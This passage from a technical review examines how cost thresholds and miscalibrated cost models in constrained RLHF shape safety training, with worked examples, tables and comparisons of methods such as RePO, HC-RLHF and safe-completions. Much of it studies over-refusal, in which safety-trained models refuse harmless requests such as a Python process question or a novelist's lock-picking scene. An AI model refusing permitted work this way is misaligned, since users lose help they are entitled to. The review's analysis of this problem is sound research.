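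A mix-up of the two columns would explain the conflict. The researchers would have had to mistake the rewards for costs, list them as harmlessness with their signs reversed, and list the real costs as helpfulness. In that case, from the strictest threshold to the loosest, the rewards would be −2.47, 3.05, 4.54 and 5.63, and the costs −12.34, −9.96, −4.26 and 1.66. The model at 1.495 would have 2.9 more reward than the one with a fixed multiplier of 3, but only 0.6 more cost.

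The corrected figures would also fit a concave frontier, because the reward gained per extra unit of cost would fall from 2.3 to 0.26 and then to 0.18 as the threshold loosens. With the printed figures, it rises from 0.4 to 3.8 and then to 5.4. The correction is an inference, but reward and cost both rise with the threshold with either set of figures.

The effect is still strangely large. Raising the threshold from 1.495 to 1.5 changed one score by 5.7 and the other by 1.5. By comparison, cutting the helpfulness preference data to 1% of its original size changed the fixed-multiplier model's reward by 0.8 and its cost by 1.5. If the multiplier followed Dai and colleagues' log-scale rule, the 0.005 increase would directly change a multiplier near 2 by about 10% over the whole run. Chance differences between runs are a more likely cause of most of the jump, but Du and colleagues don't report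 the spread across repeated runs.

The runs also probably stopped before they had settled. If each had reached its threshold, their average costs would differ by at most 0.2 on the cost model used in training. On the cost model used for scoring, they differed by 14 units, or by 8 if the figures are taken as printed. Settled runs would differ that much only if the scoring model's scale were 40 to 70 times larger, which is unlikely because both models come from the same project. The experiment therefore supports the direction of the effect but doesn't give a reliable estimate of its size.

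### Why thresholds from different papers are not comparable

The thresholds in these experiments range from −5 to 1.6, but a lower threshold is not always a stricter limit. Chittepu and colleagues used −4 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.8 for Qwen-2.5-3B, because the Llama model already had a low average cost. The calculated multiplier was larger for Qwen (2.0) than for Llama (0.6), even though Qwen's threshold looks looser.

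They describe only Bradley-Terry training on harmfulness comparisons for the cost model, and mention no safety labels to set its zero point. A cost threshold of −4 therefore has no fixed meaning in terms of safe and unsafe responses.

The same nominal threshold can also lead to very different measured costs. In an evaluation by Liu and colleagues, the first-round Safe RLHF model, trained with a threshold of 0, averaged a cost of −11.64, while their own model, with the same nominal threshold, averaged −0.58. The evaluation used different prompts from those in Safe RLHF's training, and the cost models may have differed too, so the −11.64 figure does not show how far below the threshold the Safe RLHF model was when its training ended.

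Huang and colleagues avoided part of this problem by stating thresholds relative to the reference model's average cost. An offset $b$ then cancels, because

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C+b] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[C+b] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[C].$$

The difference still depends on the scale of the cost model. It also doesn't show whether the resulting model is safe, since a reduction of 3 units may be more than enough for a mild reference model and far too little for a harmful one.

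### When the judge shares the error

Suppose a cost model scores every response 2 units too low, and training brings the average score to a threshold of −3. The true average cost is −1. If the researchers then evaluate the trained model with the same cost model, they measure −3 and wrongly conclude that the constraint holds, because the evaluation has the same offset.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, fine-tuned Pythia-70m, a very small language model, with the threshold at 0 in every run. They tracked the training objective on separate prompts, using the same learned cost as in training. This is a reasonable test of whether the algorithm converges, which was their aim, but it could not show whether the cost's zero point was misplaced.

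Du and colleagues updated the multiplier with one cost model from the Safe RLHF project and scored the results with another. Using a second cost model helps only if its errors differ from the first's. The first was trained on data from all three rounds, including the round that produced the second, so the two may share mistakes.

In Chittepu and colleagues' experiment, the responses selected with a multiplier of 0 had an average cost of −3.50 under their own cost model, which would be well within the harmless range if zero were the boundary. But they described such responses as highly harmful after scoring them with the Safe RLHF project's cost model. The zero of their own model was therefore probably well above the real boundary between safe and unsafe responses.

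Chittepu and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to rate helpfulness and harmlessness from 1 to 10. For best-of-20 selection, the ratings hardly changed between multipliers of 0, 0.6 and 2.0. They argue that GPT-4o-mini merges the two qualities into one, since its ratings of them had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned reward and cost. But its harmlessness ratings did rise with the multiplier in three other methods, which adjust the choice of each next word. The threshold may instead have had little effect on the harm that these ratings measure, at least when the method could only choose among 20 existing responses.

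Human labels are a better check because they do not depend on the cost model's zero. The fall from 53.08% to 2.45% in Safe RLHF is therefore strong evidence that the whole procedure reduced harm on those prompts. Isolating the threshold's effect would require a comparable figure for a model trained the same way at a different threshold.

### Refusals

Neither threshold sweep includes refusal rates. Dai and colleagues give only individual examples. When asked to explain the advantages of restricting access to education, the second-round model listed several, such as less crowded classrooms. The researchers counted this as a successful attack. The third-round model refused to answer and argued for wider access instead. Both models had a threshold of −3, so a stricter threshold cannot explain the refusal.

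## Why a stricter threshold can produce refusals of harmless requests

A refusal usually has the lowest cost of any response to a prompt. In the three-response example, the best policy began to include refusals once careful answers alone could no longer lower the average cost enough to meet the threshold. With many prompts, some of the refusals may be of harmless requests.

### When only refusals lower the average

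Suppose half of a model's prompts are harmful and half are harmless. The model already refuses every harmful prompt, and each refusal has a cost of −4. Its answers to harmless prompts each have a cost of −1, and refusing those prompts would also have a cost of −4. The average cost is −2.5.

At a threshold of −3, the average cost on the harmless half of the prompts has to be −2, so the model must refuse a third of them. At −3.5, it must refuse two-thirds. All the answers these refusals replace were safe. At a threshold of −2.5, scoring every response 0.5 too high would also make the model refuse a third of the harmless prompts.

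The constraint is on average cost, so lowering a safe response's cost from −1 to −4 helps satisfy it as much as lowering a harmful response's cost from +3 to 0. Refusing a harmless request can lower the average because cost models like that of Dai and colleagues also learn to rank safe responses against each other. If every safe response had the same score, replacing a harmless answer with a refusal would leave the average unchanged.

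*Safety as a Budget* (2026) reports a case in which an overstated cost raised a multiplier during training, although the error there discouraged refusals. The researchers trained vision-language models with separate limits on the rates of harm and refusal. One scorer overstated the refusal rate by 0.16, and the refusal multiplier climbed to between 1.5 and 3.0 even though the judged rate of over-refusal was only 2%. The rate of harmful responses was 7.6%, only slightly below the 8.9% for ordinary GRPO. A scorer that overstated harm would push the policy towards refusals instead.

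### Which harmless requests the model refuses

All prompts share one multiplier. Leaving out the KL penalty, the best policy refuses a prompt when the penalty it avoids is larger than the reward it loses:

$$\lambda\,(C_{\text{answer}} - C_{\text{refusal}}) > R_{\text{answer}} - R_{\text{refusal}} .$$

The table gives invented values for four requests. The cost gap is the answer's cost minus the refusal's.

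| Request | Reward lost by refusing | Correct cost gap | Refuse above $\lambda$ = | Scored cost gap | Refuse above $\lambda$ = |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe | 3 | 0 | never | 0 | never |
| How to kill a Python process | 3 | 0 | never | 4 | 0.75 |
| Lock-picking scene for a novel | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 0.4 |
| Help with a burglary | 3 | 6 | 0.5 | 6 | 0.5 |

With correct scores and a multiplier of 1, the model refuses only the burglar. With the scores in the fifth column, it also refuses the programmer and the novelist. At a multiplier of 0.45, it refuses the novelist and helps the burglar.

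An error that raises the costs of the answer and the refusal equally affects these choices only by raising $\lambda$. Errors that raise only the answer's cost determine which harmless requests the model refuses. Such errors are likely when a cost model assigns higher costs to responses with alarming words, as Pandit and colleagues found. Refusals can contain those words too. In one of their examples, a response that refused to help with social engineering, calling it dangerous and unethical, scored 0.70, on the unsafe side of zero. Training against such scores would favour refusals that don't name the danger.

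The language model can also overgeneralise even when the cost model is right. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces over-refusal to harmless wording in the harmful requests used for safety training. The model learns to refuse requests that contain this wording, even benign ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the Python question as an example of a harmless prompt that looks toxic.

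Pandit and colleagues also tested a very high penalty, with a fixed weight of 30. All their model's responses, including those to prompts designed to get around its safeguards, fell in the safe region of their cost model. But many responses that were safe and potentially useful became much less helpful. With a weight tuned between 3 and 10, many responses to the adversarial prompts stayed unsafe. This evidence comes from a plot of reward against cost rather than a count of refusals. The penalty in this method applies only while the average cost exceeds the threshold.

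### One threshold on different prompt mixes

If a share $q$ of the prompts is benign and responses to them have an average cost of $m$, the threshold allows responses to the harmful prompts an average of at most

$$\frac{d - q\,m}{1-q} .$$

The table shows this limit for $d = -3$.

| Benign share of prompts | Harmful-prompt limit if benign prompts average −6 | Harmful-prompt limit if benign prompts average −4 |
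|---|---|---|
| 0% | −3 | −3 |
| 25% | −2 | −2.7 |
| 50% | 0 | −2 |
| 75% | +6 | 0 |
| 90% | +24 | +6 |

The threshold of −3 can be severe or very lax, depending on the share of benign prompts. Suppose refusing a harmful prompt has a cost of −5, answering it in full has a cost of +8, and benign prompts average −6. If all the prompts are harmful, the threshold permits full answers to 15% of them. If half the prompts are benign, it permits full answers to 38% of the harmful ones, and if three-quarters are benign, 85%.

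The cost model's errors on benign prompts also matter more when those prompts are common. If it scores responses to them 2 units too high, so that they average −4 instead of −6, the limit on the average cost of responses to harmful prompts tightens by 2 units when half the prompts are benign and by 6 units when three-quarters are.

When a developer adds harmful prompts to the training mix, the multiplier has to rise to meet the same threshold. The higher multiplier applies to every prompt, so the model may start refusing harmless requests it used to answer. In the second round of Safe RLHF, the new adversarial prompts and the lower threshold probably both tightened the constraint.

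The limit applies only to the mix of requests used in training. If nearly all requests in everyday use are harmless, their average cost may be far below the threshold, but the trained model will still refuse the harmless requests it learned to refuse.

### Compensation between prompts

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* calls this kind of trade "safety compensation". Safe responses offset unsafe ones, so a model can be too restrictive on some prompts and still unsafe on others. In the invented requests above, at a multiplier of 0.45, refusing the novelist lowers the average cost, which leaves room under the threshold for helping the burglar.

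In one experiment, the researchers began with a model whose average cost was already below the limit of 0, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training with the constraint on average cost did not make it safer. The researchers then replaced each cost $C$ with $\max(C, 0)$, so that safe responses could no longer offset unsafe ones, and the number of unsafe responses fell. They call this method Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO).

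They also trained Llama-3.2-3B with both methods:

| Measure | Before safety training | Safe RLHF | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 7.51 | −6.92 | −12.43 |
| Responses with cost at or below 0 | 41.6% | 76.7% | 91.5% |
| Responses GPT-4 judged safe | 22.0% | 45.9% | 68.6% |
| Change in average reward | – | −1.20 | +0.16 |

The Safe RLHF model's average cost was almost 7 units below zero, yet 23% of its responses had a positive cost. RePO's average cost was much lower than that, so preventing compensation can't explain all of its advantage. A lower average might have reduced the share of unsafe responses under either method.

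RePO also gives no credit for refusing a harmless request if the answer already scores below zero. This removes one cause of over-refusal, but a harmless answer still incurs a penalty if the cost model wrongly scores it above zero. RePO's penalty weight never falls during training, although it has a cap. The comparison did not test refusals on harmless prompts.

### Refusal rates on harmless prompts

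Röttger and colleagues built XSTest, the most widely used test of over-refusal. It has 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and 200 harmful prompts, so a model can't do well by answering everything. *OR-Bench* (2024) notes that newer models easily handle XSTest questions such as "What is Harry Potter's criminal history?" and introduces harder ones. In one, the user asks for legitimate ways to protect assets from being discovered.

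Refusal rates from different tests can't be compared directly. *FalseReject* (2025) compares eight models on five tests. On average, the models refused 6.2% of the OR-Bench prompts, 12.1% of the harmless XSTest prompts and 40.7% of the prompts in FalseReject's own test. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 23.1%, 17.6% and 84.3%, respectively. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), a test for models that accept audio, Qwen3-Omni had an over-refusal rate of 48.8%.

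Scores for models trained with a cost constraint are rare. In a study by Pandit and colleagues, human judges found that the Safe RLHF model handled 221 of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts correctly and refused 179 of its 200 harmful ones. Its failure rate of about 12% on harmless prompts is close to the average for the eight general models, though the judges were different. Without scores for the same model at other thresholds, this result can't show how the threshold affected refusals.

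The cost model did far worse in the same study. On 1,000 examples from the Safe RLHF test data, it classified all 534 unsafe responses as unsafe, but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. Its accuracy was 58%, compared with the 85.8% that Dai and colleagues measured for their unified model. A large positive offset would produce this pattern, but an offset that large during training would probably have driven the multiplier very high and caused far more refusals than people found. Pandit and colleagues may therefore have used a different version of the cost model, or run it differently.

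Other kinds of safety training can also make a model refuse many more harmless requests as it becomes safer. In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), further training with DPO raised the share of safe responses from 96.0% to 97.0% on one set of prompts and from 86.0% to 94.2% on another. The share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model did not refuse fell from 91.8% to 80.7%. With a different way of selecting the training data, the share of safe responses reached 100%, but the share of harmless prompts not refused fell as low as 51.8%.

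*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compares several versions of DPO on XSTest. The strictest refused 99% of harmful prompts and answered 41.2% of harmless ones. Another refused 97% and answered 53.5%, and a third refused 91% and answered 55.6%. Reducing refusals of harmful prompts from 99% to 97% coincided with an increase of about 12 percentage points in harmless prompts answered, while the further reduction to 91% added only about 2. These results are consistent with a concave frontier that is steep at its strict end, although none of these models had a cost threshold.

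*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 models, found over-refusal rates from 0.26% to 40.70% on OR-Bench and, across models, almost no correlation between over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests ($r = -0.03$). This is compatible with a trade-off within each model. The 21 models differ in their data, size and training, so some can be better than others on both measures. A high refusal rate therefore does not by itself show that a model's threshold is strict, since poor discrimination between harmful and harmless requests could also cause it.

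### What a refusal rate leaves out

The rate depends on what counts as a refusal. *UpSafe°C* (2025) reports full and partial refusals separately for a hard subset of OR-Bench:

| Model | Full compliance | Partial refusal | Full refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.6% | 2.2% | 26.2% |
| Ordinary safety fine-tuning | 59.1% | 1.0% | 39.9% |
| UpSafe°C | 60.2% | 9.7% | 30.1% |

UpSafe°C is ten points better than ordinary fine-tuning if only full refusals count, but one point better if partial refusals count too, because the two safety-trained models fully answered almost the same share of prompts. UpSafe°C's partial refusals on this test had a median length of 2,227 characters, compared with 48 for its full refusals, so the partial ones may contain useful help. OR-Bench's classifier has a category for indirect refusals, and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) counts both direct and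 indirect refusals as over-refusal.

Automatic refusal detectors can also classify the same text differently. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) compares a search for stock refusal phrases with a trained classifier on XSTest and warns that a drop in stock phrases can overstate the drop in refusals. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a classifier counted responses to harmful prompts as engagement when the model had only redirected the user to support resources, a mistake that would hide a refusal if the prompt were harmless.

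A model can also become less useful without refusing more often. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compares models with and without safety training in several languages. On the hardest OR-Bench prompts, refusals explained most of the loss in quality. On XSTest and ordinary OR-Bench prompts, refusal rates hardly differed in most settings, so much of the loss came from worse answers. A stricter threshold could similarly replace full answers with vague ones, which a test that only measures refusals would not detect.

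These tests also consist of prompts chosen to look harmful, so a 10% refusal rate on XSTest does not mean that a model refuses 10% of harmless requests in everyday use.

### Training for safe answers instead of refusals

Models would need to refuse less often if they had better safe answers to borderline requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give such answers. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had learned either to comply or to refuse, depending mainly on the user's apparent intent. The new method judges the response instead. If a request could serve good or bad purposes, the model can give general guidance without the operational detail. It also learns to explain its refusals and suggest alternatives.

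Two reward models score each response from 0 to 1, one for helpfulness ($h$) and one for safety ($s$), and the final reward is the product of the scores, $h \cdot s$. A fully harmful answer gets zero reward, and a bare refusal gets little because its helpfulness is low. The safety score can't exceed 1, so replacing a fully compliant answer to a harmless request with a refusal doesn't raise it. A learned cost without a lower limit can still fall when a refusal replaces a safe answer, which rewards the refusal.

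Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models, one with each method, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The model trained with the new method was safer on requests with unclear intent and about as safe on benign and malicious ones. Its helpfulness, on a scale from 1 to 4, was slightly higher for benign requests and those with unclear intent, and more than a point higher for malicious ones. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, some of them harmless, it was about half a point more helpful and no less safe.

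Human reviewers who did not see OpenAI's policy compared the matched models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the new model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%.

Some of the gain in helpfulness may come from OpenAI's change to its policy on illicit behaviour, which allowed general information that the old policy would have blocked. Yuan and colleagues describe this change as part of the method. The gain may also partly reflect differences in prompts, because the automatic helpfulness scores cover only responses judged safe, and the two models' safe responses were not always to the same prompts.

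The study had no cost threshold or Lagrange multiplier, so we can only infer that better careful answers would make a strict threshold reduce the return less. The three-response example can illustrate this. At $d = -3$, the best policy there refuses two-thirds of the time and has a return of $2/3$. If the careful answer kept its reward of 2 but its cost fell from −1 to −3, the policy could give it every time, for a return of 2. At $d = -3.5$, the policy would refuse half the time instead of five-sixths. But each further unit of tightening below −3 would reduce the return more than before, because replacing a careful answer with a refusal would lower the cost by less.

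More helpful refusals would also reduce the loss of reward. If a refusal with useful alternatives had a reward of 0.5 instead of 0, the original policy's return at $d = -3$ would rise from $2/3$ to 1, although it would refuse just as often. Improving careful answers helps only if the cost model assigns them a lower cost than full answers. If a careful answer about lock-picking does not have a lower cost than a full one, a strict threshold would still favour the refusal.

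## Methods that try to make the result depend less on the threshold

A developer who is unsure of the right threshold, or of the cost model's zero point, may want a method that depends less on either. Researchers have added statistical margins, compared whole distributions of cost, fixed the penalty weight, tuned the threshold automatically and made the threshold an input to the finished policy. With each method, the user still has to choose at least one number. Only the comparison of distributions has a design that cancels a constant cost offset.

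### A margin for sampling error

A measured average cost of −0.1 does not prove that the true average is below 0, because another sample of prompts might give +0.1. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with a method called HC-RLHF:

1. Set aside some prompts for a final test.
2. Train on the rest with a Lagrange multiplier, but require the average cost plus $K$ standard deviations to be at most $d$.
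3. Generate responses to the $m$ test prompts and calculate an upper limit on the true average, $U = \bar C + t\,s/\sqrt{m}$.
4. Release the model if $U \le d$. Otherwise, return no model.

Here $\bar C$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the test costs, and $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution. The value of $t$ depends on $\delta$, the accepted probability of releasing a model that violates the constraint, and is about 1.28 for large samples at $\delta = 0.1$. The guarantee assumes that the test prompts resemble the prompts the model receives in use and that the sample mean is roughly normally distributed.

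To pass, a model needs a measured average of at most $d - t\,s/\sqrt{m}$, so the test acts as a stricter threshold. With a standard deviation of 10, the margin is:

| Test prompts | Margin |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.29 |
| 1,000 | 0.41 |
| 4,000 | 0.20 |
| 16,000 | 0.10 |

The margin used in training is larger. Chittepu and colleagues set $K$ to $4t/\sqrt{B} + 2t/\sqrt{m}$, where $B$ is the batch size, and chose the factors 4 and 2 by experiment. With 128 responses per batch and 4,000 test prompts, $K$ is about 0.5. If the cost has a standard deviation of 10, the training target is about 5 units below the nominal threshold.

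Adding an offset $b$ to every cost raises the mean by $b$ and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so it still tightens the constraint by $b$. The confidence level covers only sampling error. Suppose a cost model scores every response 1 unit too low, and the policy's true average cost is 0.5 above the threshold. The policy would pass about 21% of the time with 100 test prompts and about 97% of the time with 4,000, because the larger sample shrinks the margin that had partly compensated for the error. The cost model in these experiments learned only from Bradley-Terry comparisons, so nothing fixed its zero point.

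In 30 trials with the small model Qwen2-1.5B, at $d = 0$ and $\delta = 0.1$, Chittepu and colleagues found no violations. That is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10%. Every candidate passed the test, so the trials did not show whether the test would reject a bad model.

They then trained Llama-3.2-3B once with each method at thresholds of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12. Safe RLHF aims at the threshold itself, so a small error can leave the cost above it. It might also have passed with its threshold lowered by HC-RLHF's margin, but the researchers did not test this. The user of HC-RLHF still has to choose $d$ and $\delta$.

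### Comparing whole cost distributions

A constraint on the average can hide rare, severe harm. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, instead compare the trained model's whole distribution of costs with a reference model's. Their method, RAD, scores responses from both models, sorts each set by cost and pairs them by rank. It then adds up the amounts by which the reference model's costs are higher:

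$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\bigl(0,\; Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_{\pi}(q)\bigr)\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa .$$

$Q(q)$ is the cost that a share $q$ of responses do not exceed, and $\kappa$ is the required improvement. The multiplier rises when the total is below $\kappa$. The weights $w(q)$ can count all ranks equally or, with CVaR weights, only the most harmful responses, such as the worst tenth.

Adding $b$ to every cost raises both curves by $b$, so the offset cancels, as it does in the relative thresholds of Huang and colleagues. Errors that differ between prompts may not cancel. For example, if a cost model scores medical answers too high, those answers can fill the high-cost end of both distributions, and CVaR weights would then put most of the training pressure on them.

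The user still chooses $\kappa$, the weights and the reference model. Chittepu and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 10. The reference model's average cost was close to 0, so they gave Safe RLHF a threshold of −10 for comparison.

The constraint adds up improvements without subtracting deterioration. With equal weights, lowering costs by 12.5 units across the safest 80% of the distribution gives a total of 10, even if costs rise in the most harmful 20%. The constraint therefore guarantees the intended reduction in average cost only if costs do not rise at any rank. Chittepu and colleagues report that such deterioration typically approaches zero near the end of training.

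They trained Qwen2.5-3B with seven weightings, using three seeds for each. The cost model classified 97% of responses as safe with CVaR weights, 92% with equal weights and 93% for Safe RLHF. Since equal weights did no better than Safe RLHF, the gain from CVaR probably comes from emphasising the harmful end of the cost distribution. The CVaR model had lower rewards than Safe RLHF more often than not. These safety percentages count responses whose cost is below zero, so an offset in the cost would distort them even if it cancels in training.

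A separate test used HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The CVaR model's response was less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 28.6% of comparisons and more harmful in 24.9%. With equal weights, the figures were 38.0% and 39.8%. Both differences are small compared with the variation between seeds.

### A fixed penalty above the threshold

Pandit and colleagues remove the multiplier update and maximise

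$$J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\max\bigl(0,\; J_C(\pi) - d\bigr)$$

with a fixed $\lambda$. A penalty of this kind is exact if it has the same solution as the constrained problem, which happens when $\lambda$ is larger than the optimal multiplier $\lambda^*$. As shown earlier, exceeding the threshold by $x$ units can raise the return by at most $\lambda^* x$. The penalty is $\lambda x$, so a violation loses more than it gains.

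In the three-response example, $\lambda = 0.5$ is large enough at $d = 0$, where $\lambda^*$ is $1/3$, but too small at $d = -3$, where $\lambda^*$ is $2/3$. At $d = -3$, the policy trained with this weight always gives the careful answer, whose cost of −1 violates the constraint by 2. The user therefore has to choose both $d$ and $\lambda$, and a stricter threshold may need a larger weight.

Pandit and colleagues prove the weaker result that the violation is at most $\epsilon$ if the weight satisfies $\lambda \ge R_{\max}/\epsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. With a maximum reward of 3 and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the condition requires a weight of at least 30, although any weight above $1/3$ is exact at $d = 0$. Their proof also assumes that the best feasible return is not negative, and the required weight doubles without that assumption.

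A constant offset in the cost changes the best policy here, unlike with an ordinary fixed weight, because it moves the point at which the penalty starts. In the example at $d = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$, scoring every response's cost 3 units too high makes the policy refuse two-thirds of the time, as it does with an adjustable multiplier. An ordinary penalty with a weight of 0.5 would give the careful answer with or without this error.

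The published settings leave the threshold unclear. The cost model outputs a number between 0 and 1, but the listed thresholds are −0.4 and −0.5, with $\lambda = 20$. Under the paper's formula, no policy can meet a negative threshold, so the penalty would always be active and the method would reduce to an ordinary fixed weight. The values may follow the reversed sign convention of Dai and colleagues, which would make the thresholds 0.4 and 0.5. But an average limit of 0.4 would allow up to 40% of responses to have the worst possible score.

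Pandit and colleagues tested the penalty and their new cost model separately on the 200 prompts of JailbreakBench, which try to get around a model's safeguards. Human judges rated the responses:

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adjustable multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| New classifier | Adjustable multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% |
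| New classifier | Fixed penalty | 91.5% | 85.5% |

The fixed penalty helped with each cost model. Some of its advantage may come from the large weight, since the comparison did not keep average cost equal across the two objectives.

### Tuning the threshold during training

Honari, Soufi Enayati and colleagues (2024), in *Meta SAC-Lag*, let the training process change the threshold. In their robot tasks, the cost is an estimated probability of failure. Each training step makes three updates:

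1. Raise or lower the multiplier according to the violation.
2. Update the policy with the new multiplier.
3. Calculate how a small change in the threshold would have altered that policy, and move the threshold in the direction that increases $\lambda J_C - J_R$.

A higher threshold lowers the multiplier, which moves the policy towards higher cost. This shift increases $\lambda J_C - J_R$ if $\lambda$ is larger than the return gained per unit of cost. The threshold therefore rises when the penalty is high for the current policy and falls when it is low.

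Once the policy is optimal for its multiplier, the two quantities are equal and the threshold stops moving. If we ignore the algorithm's exploration bonus, this can happen anywhere on the return-cost frontier. The final threshold then depends on the starting values and step sizes, which the user still chooses, and the rule doesn't specify an acceptable risk of failure. An offset $b$ cancels in the last two updates but not in the first, so it has the same effect as lowering the starting threshold by $b$.

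Honari and colleagues report that their method was better than or competitive with other Lagrangian methods in five simulated tasks. They also trained a physical robot arm to pour coffee without spilling it. These results show that the tuning can work in practice, but they don't show that it finds the level of risk a user would want.

Later methods adapt the threshold but still use a target set by the user. *Safety Modulation* (2025) starts training with a threshold of $\eta d$, where $\eta > 1$, and lowers it in equal steps to $d$. With $\eta = 2$ and $d = 25$, the threshold falls from 50 to 25. This tightens the constraint only if $d$ is positive. For a language model with $d = -3$, the threshold would start at −6 and loosen to −3. Once the schedule ends, the threshold is $d$, so an offset in the cost has its full effect.

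One reason to adapt the threshold is that cost estimates can be high early in training, which has the same effect as a temporary positive offset. In *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025), an agent that planned with fixed thresholds between 1 and 25 had high early estimates and began to improve only when its estimated cost fell below the threshold. Very low thresholds stalled learning, and higher ones led to a steep rise in violations.

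*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recalculates a limit for each action by dividing the remaining budget by the remaining steps. With a budget of 25 for 1,000 steps, the limit starts at 0.025. If the agent has used 15 by the halfway point, the limit falls to 0.02. The method lowers the limit further in dense or rapidly changing traffic, but the user still chooses the total budget. A small constant error in the recorded costs would use up part of that budget, as in the earlier robot example.

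### Choosing the budget after training

A policy can take the budget as an input, as in Sauté RL, so that one training run covers many budgets. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains one policy, called SCARED, on many tasks, with the remaining cost budget as an input. In a new task, the user enters a budget, and the policy adapts from its recent experience without weight updates.

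The policy may not use the input well. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several methods across a range of budgets. With a budget near 1, SCARED's return stayed below 10, while the paper's own method achieved a return above 40 and stayed within the budget. A third method, Safe Meta, had an even higher return, but its average cost was about 6. A sweep with one of these policies shows what that policy does at each budget, which may be far from the best achievable result.

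*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) varied the budgets in the training data. The policy imitates a teacher that explores more when it has more budget left. Training on varied budgets gave a higher return and a lower cost than training on a single fixed budget in two of five environments.

They also added a multiplier that changes while the policy is in use. A separate part of the network predicts the immediate cost $\hat c(a)$ of each action $a$, and the policy becomes

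$$\pi_\lambda(a) \propto \pi(a)\, e^{-\lambda \hat c(a)} .$$

After each episode, $\lambda$ rises if the actual cost exceeded the budget and falls if it was lower. This reduced the average cost in all five environments, but it also reduced the average return in four. Much of the cost reduction may therefore come from giving up return. The method does not guarantee that the policy meets its budget, partly because the network predicts only the next step's cost.

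A constant error in $\hat c$ cancels when the probabilities are normalised, but a constant error in the recorded costs changes both $\lambda$ and the remaining budget that the policy receives as an input.

For language models, Chittepu and colleagues calculate the multiplier after training. Their method, which produced the best-of-20 results described earlier, scores a set of sampled responses once, then reweights them to estimate the average cost at any trial value of $\lambda$. A binary search quickly finds the value that meets the threshold. The same samples work for every threshold, so testing many thresholds takes very little compute. An offset still acts as a stricter threshold, and the calibration may fail if users' prompts differ from those used to generate the samples.

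Pandit and colleagues also select among sampled responses, but apply their penalty to each response separately, so harmless responses cannot offset harmful ones. When their method selected from ten responses per prompt, a human expert judged 76 of 80 selected responses safe, compared with 49 of 80 for Safe RLHF. The two sets of responses came from differently trained models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the selection rule. The user still has to choose a threshold and a penalty weight.

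### What a training report should state

To let others judge a threshold, a training report should include:

- **The constraint and its units.** The report should give the inequality with its signs, and state whether the cost applies to a step, a response or an episode and whether training discounts it. For a learned cost, it should also give the range and standard deviation of the scores and the mix of prompts behind the average. A threshold of −0.4 would then be easy to interpret.

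- **The location of zero on held-out labels.** People should label responses that the cost model has not seen, including some from the trained policy. The report can then give the share of safe and unsafe responses on each side of zero, and the score at which half the responses are unsafe. If that score is +1, the zero point is probably about one unit too low. Separate figures for each type of prompt would reveal errors that cancel in the overall average.

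- **Results at several thresholds.** These should include return, measured cost and the variation between seeds, and for language models also human-judged harm and refusals of harmless requests. In Li and colleagues' runs with true costs, raising the limit from 20 to 35 in Push more than doubled the return, while raising it from 5 to 20 in Walker2d added less than 1%.

- **The final multiplier and slack.** A multiplier of zero with positive slack means that the constraint had no effect at the end of training. A multiplier that is still rising, or has reached its cap, while the slack is negative suggests that the threshold is infeasible, too strict for the method or affected by an offset. If training has settled, the multipliers at two thresholds also show how much an error in the zero point matters. In the three-response example with $\beta = 1$, the multiplier is 0.71 at $d = -2$ and 1.00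 at $d = -3$. Scoring every response one unit too high at $d = -2$ therefore lowers the best achievable objective by between 0.71 and 1.00.
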